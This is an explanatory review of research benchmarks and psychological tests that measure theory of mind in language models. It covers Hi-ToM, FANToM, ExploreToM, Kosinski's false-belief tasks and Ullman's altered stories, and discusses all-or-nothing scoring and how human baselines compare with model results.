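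He and colleagues tested four models in June 2023. GPT-4 did best, answering 58.1% of questions correctly, or 59.9% when it explained its reasoning first. The others scored between 27.5% and 46.3%. The researchers also calculated a joint accuracy, which credits an answer only if the model also answered all the lower-order questions about the same story correctly. This measure fell from nearly perfect on questions about reality to nearly zero at the fourth order.

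The false messages lowered scores, but the cause of the errors is unclear. People don't normally decide whom to trust by who left a room last, so a model might fail by ignoring the listed assumptions rather than by losing track of nested beliefs.

GPT-4 did much better on a different test of higher orders. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) covers orders two to six and reports that GPT-4 performed at the level of adults, with Google's Flan-PaLM close behind. The number of nested minds therefore cannot be the only reason Hi-ToM was so hard. Its long stories, many containers and trust rules probably matter too.

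### Conversations and all-or-nothing scoring

Stories sometimes reveal the answer with a remark such as "Carlos did not see this". *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations instead, because people talking to each other seldom say what someone else doesn't know. A version of GPT-3 wrote the 256 group conversations, in which people leave and rejoin. In one, Kailey goes to get a coffee, and while she is away, Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever.

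Each such fact leads to six kinds of question, all of which depend on who was there to hear it:

- What breed does Kailey think the dog is, in the model's own words?
- Which of two descriptions of Kailey's belief is right?
- Who could correctly say what breed the dog is? The model lists the names.
- Could this person say what breed it is? The model answers yes or no for each person.
- Who knows that the dog is a golden retriever? The model lists the names.
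- Does this person know it? The model again answers yes or no for each person.

The strictest score requires all six to be right. The comparison with people uses a score that leaves out the free-form answer. On that score, people got 87.5%, and OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4, reasoning step by step, got 26.6% in June and 14.8% in October. ChatGPT got 3.7% and Llama 2 70B got 0.4%.

All-or-nothing scoring lowers results even for a respondent who makes few mistakes. Someone who answers each of six questions correctly 90% of the time gets all six right 53% of the time (0.9⁶) if the mistakes are independent. With the same accuracy on each question, the score can range from 40%, if no two mistakes fall in the same set, to 90%, if the respondent always misses all six together.

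| Right on each question | All of 3 right | All of 5 right | All of 6 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 91% | 86% | 83% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 53% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 26% |
| 60% | 22% | 8% | 5% |

The last row helps explain Hi-ToM's joint accuracy. A model with 60% accuracy on each of five independent questions would get credit at the fourth order only 8% of the time.

The arithmetic also affects FANToM's comparison of models with people. The graduate students who set the human score answered only three questions per set, because their lists already answered the yes-or-no questions. The models had to get all five kinds right. If mistakes were independent, GPT-4's 26.6% would correspond to about 77% on each kind of question and about 45% on sets of three. That is still far below the human score of 87.5%, which is based on only 32 sets, even allowing for its margin of error of about 11 points.

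A consistent respondent would score only slightly lower with the extra questions, since anyone who leaves Kailey off the list should also answer "no" when asked about her. The low scores therefore reflect inconsistency as well as the number of questions. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's answers about a given person agreed 73% of the time in June. Kim and colleagues call correct answers "illusory" theory of mind when the model fails other questions that need the same reasoning.

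Reasoning step by step changed both the number and the kind of mistakes. Most models became less likely to list people who had missed the information, but more likely to leave out people who had heard it. Training on the dataset did not remove the inconsistency either. A fine-tuned version of Google's Flan-T5 did as well as people on individual question types but got only 53.7% of the full sets right.

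### Searching for hard stories

Most randomly generated stories are poor tests of theory of mind. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, generated stories using the three kinds of event in ToMi and found that in at least 78% of them, every belief question had the same answer whichever character it was about. Their system, ExploreToM, instead searches for stories that lead a chosen model to answer questions incorrectly.

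It adds events that earlier generators lacked. Characters can pass on information privately at any point, watch through a security camera, or miss something in front of them because they are looking at a phone. The search then works as follows:

1. A language model suggests a setting, with names, rooms, objects and topics of conversation.
2. The program extends an unfinished story by three events at a time and updates its records of what everyone believes.
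3. It puts questions about each unfinished story to the target model and marks the answers.
4. It continues with the stories that have the lowest cost, and repeats until it has evaluated 50 unfinished stories.

The cost of a story s is

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

where g(s) is the model's accuracy so far. The other term, h(s), is a penalty for stories unlikely to meet the researchers' requirements, such as having exactly three people. It equals 0.1 times the share of random continuations that fail to meet them. Suppose a model gets four of ten questions right and 20 of 50 continuations fail. The cost is 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.44, so the search prefers this story to one on which the model gets half the questions right, whatever that story's penalty.

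The researchers ran the search in December 2024 against GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. The paper's abstract gives accuracies as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama, but these are each model's worst results among 18 combinations of event types. GPT-4o's best was 77%. On a random sample of 1,000 questions from the stories generated to be hard for it, GPT-4o scored 61%. That figure doesn't estimate its accuracy on ordinary stories, because the search kept the hard ones. HellaSwag's filter lowered BERT's score in the same way. The difficulty also carried over between models. GPT-4o scored 68% on stories chosen to be hard for Llama and 74% on those chosen to be hard for Mixtral.

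A human check matched the program's answers on 99 of 100 questions, so the stories were not just confusing. Many of the models' failures did not involve differing beliefs. GPT-4o scored 37% on questions to which every character would give the same answer, compared with 58% on questions where the answer depended on the character. Llama and Mixtral also scored lower on the first kind. The models often failed to track where things were, which would make them fail belief questions even if they understood belief.

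ExploreToM can also produce training data. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 80,000 ExploreToM questions raised its score from 68% to 95% on ToMi and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM. The model gained six points on BigToM but nothing on FANToM, where it stayed below 1%. Sclar and colleagues suspect that FANToM's conversations were too long for a model trained on short texts. A simpler possible explanation is that the model mostly learned to handle stories built like those it trained on.

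### Broader tests and newer models

A model can do well on false-belief stories and badly on other tests of social understanding. For *ToMBench* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues wrote 2,860 questions by hand to keep them out of training data. The questions cover 31 abilities and eight kinds of task, including hints, persuasion and tactless remarks. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 75.3% across the tasks, compared with 85.4% for twenty graduate students, but it beat the students on the false-belief task. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the many published examples of false-belief stories and their formulaic plots, in which one person moves something while another is away.

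*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tests 22 models on 46 kinds of task, with more than 8,000 questions in Chinese and English. Llama 2 models from 2023 scored 45–55%, while GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, both from late 2025, scored above 80%. Most models did very well on questions about emotions, desires and indirect speech.

The results were much worse on some tasks that people find trivial. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on recognising hidden emotions but 62% on the See-Know Task, which tests whether a model can infer what someone knows from what that person has seen. Children pass that kind of task before they can recognise hidden emotions. On questions about what another person perceives, the median accuracy was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, although the human annotators always agreed on the answers.

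Tong and colleagues take the reversed order of difficulty as a sign that models match language patterns and lack people's grounding in perception. The test conditions allow other explanations. The models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, which makes it harder to work out what someone can see from another position. The questions on that skill were also built from only five examples. GPT-5.1 wrote most of the benchmark's scenes but couldn't produce acceptable new ones for this spatial task, so the researchers made them by swapping the nouns in those five. A model that misreads one of the five layouts will get every copy of it wrong.

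GPT-5.1's role might also have raised its score, because the researchers revised or discarded questions where its answers differed from the annotators'. The study predates the strongest models of late 2026, so its results provide little evidence about them.

### Where the failures lie

A wrong answer doesn't show at which step a model went wrong, and a model can make a mistake and still answer correctly. Suppose that after Bob leaves, Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box, yet wrongly state that Bob thinks Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) tests for such errors by asking models to write out the facts and every character's beliefs for 895 ToMBench stories.

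The score, F1, combines precision, the share of the model's statements that match a reference list, with recall, the share of the reference list that the model's statements cover:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one example, Xiao Hong wants a bigger office that her colleague Xiao Li occupies. The model writes six statements, all of which match entries on the list. They cover five of the list's six entries and omit that the two are colleagues. Precision is therefore 1, recall is 5/6, and F1 is 0.91.

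Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average F1 of 61.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. It correctly answered 80.7% of ToMBench's ordinary questions about the same stories. The two scores measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean that a fifth of its right answers were lucky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and it had scored only 72.9 against lists written by people. A model can therefore lose many points by phrasing or selecting beliefs differently. GPT-5 judged the matches, and scores rose by 14 to 19 points when Llama 3.3 judged them instead.

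The comparisons within the study are more informative. Models recovered the facts of a story more reliably than its characters' beliefs. They also ranked differently at writing out beliefs than at answering ordinary questions. Google's Gemma 3 27B came second at writing out beliefs but last of the nine models at answering questions. Sometimes a model answered every question about a story correctly but wrote that a character knew about an event that happened while that character was away.

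Another way to locate failures is to help the model with one step and see whether its answers improve. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) splits the task into two prompts, a method called SimToM. In response to the first, the model lists the events the character knows about. The second contains only those events and the original question. For Nathan, the shortened story ends with the banana in the basket, so the question about his belief becomes a simple question about where the banana is.

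The table shows accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions, where guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | SimToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 39.3% | 16.5% | 35.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.3% | 34.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4 | 25.5% | 74.3% | 87.8% |

GPT-4 scored so far below chance when answering directly that it must usually have named the object's real location. Yet when asked separately what the character knew, it was mostly right. Asking GPT-3.5 to work out what the character knew and answer the question in a single prompt helped much less than using two prompts. When people removed what the character didn't know from the stories, the models came close to solving the benchmarks. The models' main difficulty with these stories was therefore leaving out that information, rather than answering the question once it was gone.

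Other work places the difficulty at a later step. According to Bawatneh and colleagues, Jung and others found in 2024 that models can identify what a character perceives but still struggle to infer from this what the character believes. SimToM's second prompt largely avoids that inference by removing everything the character missed.

Prompts of this kind have done less for small models on harder stories. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tried several on Hi-ToM, including SimToM and a prompt that has the model keep a symbolic record of beliefs. The best of them raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 41.4% to 47.5% and Qwen 2.5 7B's from 40.7% to 43.8%. Showing each model up to four answered questions from the same group of stories raised both scores to about 60%.

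Saxena and colleagues warn against reading too much into either result. An improvement shows that the model can do better with help than its original score suggested, but not that it already had the necessary knowledge. On Hi-ToM, example questions with answers may also show a model how to apply the unusual rules about whom to trust, which a prompt about perspective doesn't explain.

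## Psychological tests given to models and to people

The generated datasets are large but have small human baselines. FANToM's, for example, comes from graduate students answering 32 sets of questions. Psychologists tend to write only a few dozen items, often modelled on tests long used on people, and in some studies they give the same items to models and to hundreds or thousands of people.

### Kosinski's forty tasks

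The best-known of these studies is by Kosinski, who first posted it in February 2023 and published the final version in the journal PNAS in November 2024. The final version has 20 unexpected-contents tasks and 20 unexpected-transfer tasks. Each task has 16 prompts, including those for its true-belief controls and swapped versions, which makes 640 in all. Half of the prompts are about the facts and half are about the character's belief.

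The table shows how often in 1,000 attempts the June 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly completed the belief prompt for the popcorn story, in which Sam tells a friend what she has found.

| Version of the story | Correct word | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Popcorn in the bag, "chocolate" on the label, Sam doesn't look inside | chocolate | 100% |
| The same with popcorn and chocolate swapped | popcorn | 100% |
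| Sam looks inside, then reads the false label | popcorn | 88.5% |
| The label is accurate | popcorn | 99.7% |
| A cousin tells Sam what is in the bag | popcorn | 99.6% |

Kosinski set the model to vary its answers for these 1,000 attempts. He used the least random setting to score GPT-4, so the wrong answers in the third row (11.5%) didn't lower its score.

He also revealed the story one sentence at a time. Before the story began, GPT-4 usually had Sam say the bag was full of money. After the first sentence, it switched to popcorn. Chocolate became more likely once the false label appeared, and almost certain after the sentence in which Sam does not look inside. Because the story mentions popcorn and chocolate equally often, GPT-4 can't have relied on word counts, though it might have learned how stories of this type usually go.

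GPT-3-davinci-002, from January 2022, solved 5% of the tasks. GPT-3-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo, from November 2022 and March 2023, each solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%. Using the percentages that Wellman and colleagues pooled, Kosinski places the 20% score below that of the average three-year-old and the 75% score level with that of six-year-olds.

This comparison makes the models look younger than they would if Kosinski had scored them as psychologists score children. A model with 98% accuracy on each of a task's 16 prompts would solve only 72% of the tasks (0.98¹⁶) if its errors were independent. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4's 75% corresponds to about 98% accuracy per prompt and the older models' 20% to about 90%. Accuracy on the belief prompts may have been lower, since half of the prompts ask only about facts. Nobody knows how six-year-olds would do under Kosinski's rule, but those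 who fail true-belief controls would do badly.

Children find the contents and transfer tasks equally hard, but GPT-4 solved 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks. Kosinski takes the .98 correlation between models' scores on the two types of task as a sign of a single underlying ability. The correlation is weak evidence for an ability specific to beliefs, because the eleven models ranged from GPT-1 to GPT-4 and would probably rank in a similar order on most language tests.

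The scores in the February 2023 preprint were much higher. GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 90% of the original tasks, which had no true-belief controls. Its score fell to 60% after Kosinski revised the stories in response to reviewers, and to 20% when he added the controls. GPT-4's score fell from 95% to 75% after both changes, although the 95% is for its March 2023 version and the 75% is for its June version.

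A model that simply assumed characters are always wrong would have failed every control and solved no tasks, so the drop from 60% to 20% doesn't prove that GPT-3 had been doing this. The controls also raised the number of prompts per task from four to 16. A model that gets all four prompts right 60% of the time would get four such groups right 13% of the time (0.6⁴), even if the controls were no harder than the original stories. GPT-3 did slightly better than that. The earlier drop, from 90% to 60%, is more revealing because it came from changes to the false-belief stories themselves.

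### The letter in PNAS

In July 2025, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) responded in a PNAS letter, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* They start from Morgan's canon, a traditional rule in animal research that advises against crediting an animal with a higher mental ability if a simpler one would explain its behaviour. They accept that the rule may lack justification but ask for similar care with language models. They mention two simpler explanations. Developers may have trained the newer models on theory-of-mind tasks, or the models may have picked up the pattern of such stories from text and feedback produced by people, who do have a theory of mind.

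The letter's evidence for deliberate training is the "sudden jump" in scores between models. The all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates that jump, since an increase of about eight points in accuracy per prompt could raise the score from 20% to 75%. Deliberate training is still possible, and Hu and colleagues raised a similar concern about closed models, but the scores are no better evidence for it than for other explanations.

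Pang and colleagues propose two kinds of test. The first keeps the usual story but makes the container transparent, so a model that still attributes a false belief has probably learned the pattern of the story. In response to Ullman's altered tasks, Kosinski had already argued that a model might fail such an item because it doesn't understand transparency, just as a child might fail an intelligence test for not knowing the word "regatta". The second kind avoids this problem by using stories whose whole structure differs from that of published tests, since new names and objects alone leave the familiar pattern in place. Pang and colleagues do not deny that models could have a theory of mind, but they want evidence from many kinds of test before anyone attributes one to them.

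### The same stories for GPT-3 and for people

Kosinski took his human figures from earlier studies of other stories. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave the same 192 short passages to GPT-3 and to people in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*. In one, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket, either while Sean watches or while he is in the kitchen. The passage ends with "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the", and the person or model supplies the next word. The researchers also varied which place the passage mentions first and last, and mentioned both places equally often.

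They measured GPT-3's preference as a log-odds, which compares the probabilities of the starting place and the final place:

log-odds = log P(start) − log P(end)

Suppose GPT-3 gives "box" a probability of 0.30 and "basket" 0.10. The log-odds is log 3, or about 1.1, and it is positive when the model gives the place where Sean left the book the higher probability. If GPT-3 is sensitive to what Sean knows, the log-odds should be lower when he sees the book being moved, and it was. If we count the more probable place as its answer, GPT-3 (text-davinci-002, from 2022) was right 74.5% of the time.

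The wording of the last sentence affected GPT-3's answers when it shouldn't have. After "Sean thinks", GPT-3 leaned towards the place where Sean had left the book, and after "Sean goes to get", towards the place where the book really was. Trott and colleagues suggest GPT-3 had learned that, in written English, explicit statements about what someone thinks often go with mistaken beliefs.

The 82.7% accuracy for people depends on which answers are included. The researchers recruited 1,156 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and each person read one passage. Overall accuracy was 55.8%. Leaving out answers that named neither place raised it to 73.1%, just below GPT-3. The 82.7% covers the 613 people who remained after the researchers also removed anyone who failed to recall where the book was at the start or end.

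The researchers had committed in advance to the rule that removed nearly half the sample, so they did not choose it after seeing the results to make people look better. Three-quarters of the wrong answers to the recall questions named neither of the two places, which suggests that those participants had barely read the passage. The higher figure, though well short of 100%, is therefore a better estimate of what attentive readers can do.

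Trott and colleagues wanted to know whether people could learn to reason about beliefs from language alone. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains the comparison. If a language model's probabilities fully predict people's answers, exposure to language could in principle be enough. If the character's knowledge helps to predict people's answers even after accounting for the model's probabilities, people must be using something more. Trott and colleagues found that the character's knowledge did help, and concluded that people also rely on other mechanisms, such as an innate capacity or experience outside language.

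That conclusion depends heavily on GPT-3 being a good measure of what text can teach. A better model might have done as well as people, leaving no gap to explain. Later models made almost no mistakes on stories of this kind, but their developers also trained them on people's judgements of their replies, so their success doesn't settle whether text alone is enough. Trott and colleagues had avoided models trained that way for this reason.

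### Five tests and the faux pas puzzle

A year before Pang and colleagues asked for several kinds of test, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) had partly met that request by using five in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. Besides using false-belief stories, they tested whether models could recognise irony, understand hints such as a remark about the heat from someone beside a closed window, explain behaviour in socially complicated stories, and spot a faux pas (a remark that unintentionally offends someone).

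About 50 people took each test, and each model took it 15 times in separate chats. Including the follow-up experiments, the study had 1,907 human participants. It tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in April 2023 and Llama 2 70B later that year. The table compares each model with people, and "same" means no clear difference.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Same | Same | Same |
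| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hints | Better | Same | Worse |
| Strange Stories | Better | Same | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Worse | Better |

The models and the people all scored close to 100% on the false-belief stories, so their scores on that test showed no clear differences between them. For the four of the five tests that were already public, the researchers wrote new items with the same logic but different content. GPT-4 did about as well on the new items as on the old ones, which is evidence against it having memorised the answers.

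Oddly, the weakest model did best on the faux pas test. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 said that Jill would be hurt, but it often replied that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. Only two of 349 responses stated that the speaker did know. GPT-4's reply could be defended, since the story never states what Lisa knew, but it counts as wrong under the marking scheme.

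Strachan and colleagues considered three possible reasons for GPT-4's errors. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, it might generate the right explanation but be unable to choose between it and others, or it might identify the most likely explanation but not commit to it. To test these, they asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered every item correctly, which supports the third reason.

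The right answer was "didn't know" in every story, so a model that always assumed ignorance would get a perfect score. The researchers therefore wrote six more stories in three versions each. In one version the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, in another it suggested that the speaker did know, and in the third it suggested neither. They gave these to 900 people as well.

GPT-4's answers moved in the right direction in both cases, as people's did. When the remark gave no hint, GPT-4 declined to choose in 42 of 90 responses, and people did so in 28 of 303. Llama 2 answered much the same whether the remark gave no hint or suggested knowledge. In every version of every story, it reported that someone had said something offensive. Llama 2 probably scored high on the original test because it tended to attribute ignorance.

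The follow-up tests reverse the ranking based on the faux pas scores alone. GPT-4 scored low mostly because it was cautious, while Llama 2's high score came mostly from a bias that happened to match the correct answers. Strachan and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's caution comes from training meant to stop models from making things up, but they did not test this.

As in earlier studies, the GPT models did badly on altered false-belief stories, such as those with transparent containers. But the 757 people who read the stories also failed on half of the alterations. Researchers had assumed that anyone with a theory of mind would have no trouble with such changes. Without the human data, they would have counted every model error against the models.

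### Strange Stories, for children and adults

In the Strange Stories test, which the psychologist Francesca Happé introduced in 1994, test-takers explain why characters say things that aren't literally true. In one story, a girl who wants a rabbit for Christmas unwraps a pile of books and tells her parents that she is really happy with them. The test-taker must say whether what she said is true and why she said it. A good answer mentions her parents' feelings. Other stories involve sarcasm, a practical joke and a double bluff.

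Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, gave this test and two versions of the Sally-Anne test to 11 models and to 37 Dutch and international-school children aged seven and eight. Another 36 children, aged nine and ten, took a test of nested beliefs. For each story in the first three tests, a correct answer earned one point, and two raters gave up to two more for the explanation. The models received the original version of each story, a version with only the names and objects changed, and a completely new scenario built around the same idea.

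Instruction-tuned GPT models did best and often outscored the children. Several models without instruction tuning also outscored the children on the first-order Sally-Anne test, but they matched the children or did worse on the second-order version. Only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored above the children on both.

These comparisons are complicated by the explanations, which accounted for two-thirds of the points and which the children had to type. A seven-year-old who knows why Sally will look in the box may still write very little, whereas language models are especially good at writing fluent explanations. The models without instruction tuning had another advantage. Their output went off topic so often that the researchers gave them the correct answer before asking them to explain it. Children and instruction-tuned models had to explain their own answers, even if those were wrong.

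The GPT-3 model that Kosinski had tested did poorly here. Van Duijn and colleagues think this is because they asked it open questions, while Kosinski had it complete sentences. The same model can therefore appear ahead of or behind children depending on how researchers put the question.

A later study, *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues, 2026), compared five models with adults on an adapted version of the Strange Stories. The stories varied in how many useful clues they contained and whether they included distracting details. The earlier and smaller models depended strongly on the number of clues, and the distractions hurt their performance to some extent. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, performed about as well as the adults even in the hardest conditions.

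Varying the clues is more informative than a single overall score. If a model succeeds only when the text almost states the character's motive, it may be matching the question to the nearest relevant sentence. GPT-4o's success with few clues is harder to explain that way, though the stories still come from a well-known test.

### Beliefs nested several deep

*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, published in a journal in January 2026, tested models and people on seven new stories of about 200 words each. Each story has ten true-or-false statements about nested mental states and ten about facts. The study collected 29,259 responses from people in the UK, each of whom judged one statement. It tested the Google models in February 2023, GPT-3.5 in December 2023 and GPT-4 in January 2024.

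The paper numbers orders of theory of mind one higher than usual. In its count, children reach second order at age four or five, when they pass ordinary false-belief tasks, and the fourth order of Hi-ToM is equivalent to its fifth. Its sixth order would therefore be the fifth in the usual count.

| Order in the study | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | PaLM | GPT-3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 54% | 96% |
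| 3 | 95% | 95% | 55% | 52% | 93% |
| 4 | 73% | 79% | 59% | 57% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 77% | 61% | 59% | 98% |
| 6 | 93% | 71% | 57% | 41% | 82% |
| All | 89% | 84% | 59% | 52% | 90% |

The abstract states that GPT-4 exceeded adults at the sixth order, but the difference between 93% and 82% was not statistically significant. The significant difference was at the fifth order, where people did better than GPT-4. Each order has only 14 different statements, which the researchers presented in four ways, so one or two confusing statements can move a score by several points. That may also be why people did better at the fifth order than at the fourth. The researchers suggest instead that people switch to a different mental process at the fifth order, and that GPT-4 may have learned this pattern from human writing.

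The scores in the human column come from majority votes on each statement, like the human scores for CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande. GPT-4 therefore scored as well as the majority vote of a large group, which is a harder standard than the average person's score.

PaLM and Flan-PaLM are the same size and had the same pretraining, but Google also trained Flan-PaLM to follow instructions. Flan-PaLM scored 25 points higher. Van Duijn and colleagues had found a similar advantage for instruction-tuned models. They proposed that rewarding cooperative replies teaches a model to consider the person it is talking to, much as children learn from the responses they get.

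A less interesting possibility is that models without instruction tuning handle the question format badly. PaLM answered "true" 73% of the time when the question offered "true or false" and 47% when it offered "false or true". The order made no difference to Flan-PaLM. PaLM also scored only 60% on the factual statements, compared with 94% for Flan-PaLM, which means much of the gain from instruction tuning was not specific to reasoning about minds.

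### Whether the tests measure the same thing in models

A test's validity depends partly on who takes it, so a test can be valid for children but not for a language model. A four-year-old who passes the Sally-Anne test has almost certainly never read about it, whereas a language model's training text may include decades of articles explaining the answer. Even on new stories, a model may have learned that when someone leaves the room and an object moves, the answer is usually the old location. True-belief controls make that shortcut less useful, but they also appear in published research and so may be in the training text too.

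False-belief tasks may be difficult for children and models for different reasons. Children have to set aside what they know about where the object is. Strachan and colleagues suggest that a model has no viewpoint of its own to set aside, so the test may be easier for a model for reasons that have little to do with understanding other people. Results from some earlier models do not fit this explanation well. On ToMi, GPT-3 often named the object's latest location, which is the mistake that three-year-olds make, although a model could make it by favouring whatever the text mentioned last.

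Even in people, some of these tests measure more than one ability. Babarczy and colleagues cite work suggesting that Strange Stories scores reflect a mixture of social and language skills. One version for schoolchildren adds stories about physical events to separate trouble understanding minds from general trouble with reading and inference, and such comparisons are at least as necessary when testing models.

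Passing a test also doesn't guarantee that someone will use the ability outside it. Autistic people often pass structured tests in which a researcher asks them directly about someone's thoughts, but have difficulty applying the same reasoning spontaneously. In *Stunning AI discovery* (Dolan, 2024), Strachan said his team had no evidence yet that models could use their inferences to guide interactions with people. He added that tests designed for people rest on the assumption that the test-taker has a mind.

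Comparing mistakes can reveal differences that total scores hide. *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2026) compared GPT-4o's errors with people's on a test of judging someone's mental state from a photograph of their eyes. When the faces were upright, the two sets of errors had a similar structure. When the faces were upside down, GPT-4o's errors were highly consistent but followed a different pattern from people's.

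## Altered versions of theory-of-mind tests that models pass

A model that has learned the usual plot of false-belief stories can pass new ones without working out what the characters saw. Kosinski's true-belief controls guard against this, and other researchers have gone further by changing details such as whether a container is transparent. These changes alter what the character believes, so a model that relies on the usual plot instead of tracking those beliefs will still give the original answer, which is now wrong.

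In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) gives a single failure more weight than a high average and uses multiplication to explain why. If a machine answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, its average is above 99%, yet the one failure suggests that it has memorised its times tables and cannot multiply. The argument works only if the altered story is easy for anyone who understands beliefs. Ullman assumed that it was, based on what children are known to understand, and did not test people.

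### Ullman's eight alterations

Ullman used Kosinski's stories and the best model from the first version of Kosinski's paper. Ullman calls this model GPT-3.5, while Kosinski calls it GPT-3-davinci-003 in his final paper. The model had passed both original stories. One is about Sam and the mislabelled popcorn. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark then moves the cat to a box.

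The model completed two sentences about each altered story. The first is about a character's belief, as in "John thinks that the cat is in the". The second is about something that follows from that belief, such as where John will look for the cat, or what Sam, who is delighted with the bag, loves eating. The table gives the probability the model assigned to the original answer ("chocolate", or the container where John left the cat), which is wrong for the altered story.

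| What changes in the story | Wrong answer, direct question | Wrong answer, indirect question |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is *on* the basket, then *on* the box, and John looks around | 97% | 74% |
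| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

The wrong answer was more probable in 15 of the 16 cases. The last row is especially informative because Mark put the cat in the box himself, and his belief is no harder to work out than John's. Ullman suspected that GPT-3.5 had learned a pattern from many Sally-Anne stories, in which people look for things where they are not.

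Some of the altered stories are less clear than others. If Sam can neither read the label nor see inside the bag, she has no reason to expect either chocolate or popcorn, so that story has no good completion, although a 98% probability for "chocolate" is still wrong. The phone-call story keeps the original statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which is hard to reconcile with his believing Mark. But these problems can't explain all the errors, because GPT-3.5 also failed when John looked carefully around a room with transparent containers, and when the cat's tail was sticking out of an ordinary box.

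Ullman first reported that GPT-3.5 got both questions about the transparent bag wrong. He later traced one of the errors to an extra space before a sentence in the prompt. Removing the space changed the more probable answer to what Sam loves eating from "chocolate" to "popcorn", at 58%. Because the result from a single story can depend on a detail no reader would notice, the pattern across Ullman's stories is stronger evidence than the result from any one of them.

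### Clever Hans

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) asked whether language models pass theory-of-mind tests by picking up on regularities in the text. The title refers to a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The horse could not calculate and was responding to slight hints from the person asking.

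They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and AI21 Labs on six sets of questions, though they did not run every model on every set. Google's Flan-T5 scored 96% on short stories about the behaviour of triangles and circles, such as how a circle feels when a triangle bursts through the door. But on a test of what follows from sentences like "John knows that Ann thinks that there is milk in the kitchen", no model beat the 63% scored by always giving the most common answer. Scores tended to be higher on older tests, possibly because researchers make new tests harder as models improve, or because the old ones are more likely to be in the models' training data.

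For the sixth set, Shapira and colleagues applied Ullman's alterations to Kosinski's 40 stories wherever the alterations fit. The set had 183 items, including the original stories and some true-belief versions. The models chose between two possible answers, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original stories about moved objects and 83.3% when someone told the character about the move. It scored 68.8% when the question was about the other person, and 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on a container instead of in it. On those last two versions, GPT-4 may sometimes have replied "both" or "none of the above" instead of naming the old place.

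An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, had scored 66.7% and 71.4% on the two alterations that GPT-4 always failed. These scores don't show that it understood more, because the right answer to these altered stories is the object's real location. A model that tends to name the real location can answer correctly without tracking anyone's beliefs.

ChatGPT also made this kind of mistake on a story with no unusual details. Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B while both of them are in the room. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she had not seen the move.

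Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for such errors. First, people rarely write down what is obvious, so the stories in a model's training text usually contain a surprise, and a story about a character who sees the truth would be dull. Second, models trained to be helpful may treat every detail in a request as important, including a label that the character cannot read.

They conclude that GPT-4 had some theory-of-mind abilities but not robust ones. They also propose that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. That rule is too strict, because people would fail it too. Strachan and colleagues found that the people they tested failed half of the alterations of this kind, and point out that the alterations often change the physical situation too. A respondent who gets the transparent bag wrong may be sticking to the familiar plot, or may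 not have considered what transparency means.

### Finding the step that fails

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to separate these explanations. Their method, SCALPEL, changes a few words at a time in a story the model got wrong, so that each edit supplies one inference the model might be missing. If an edit raises the score, the model probably had trouble with that inference.

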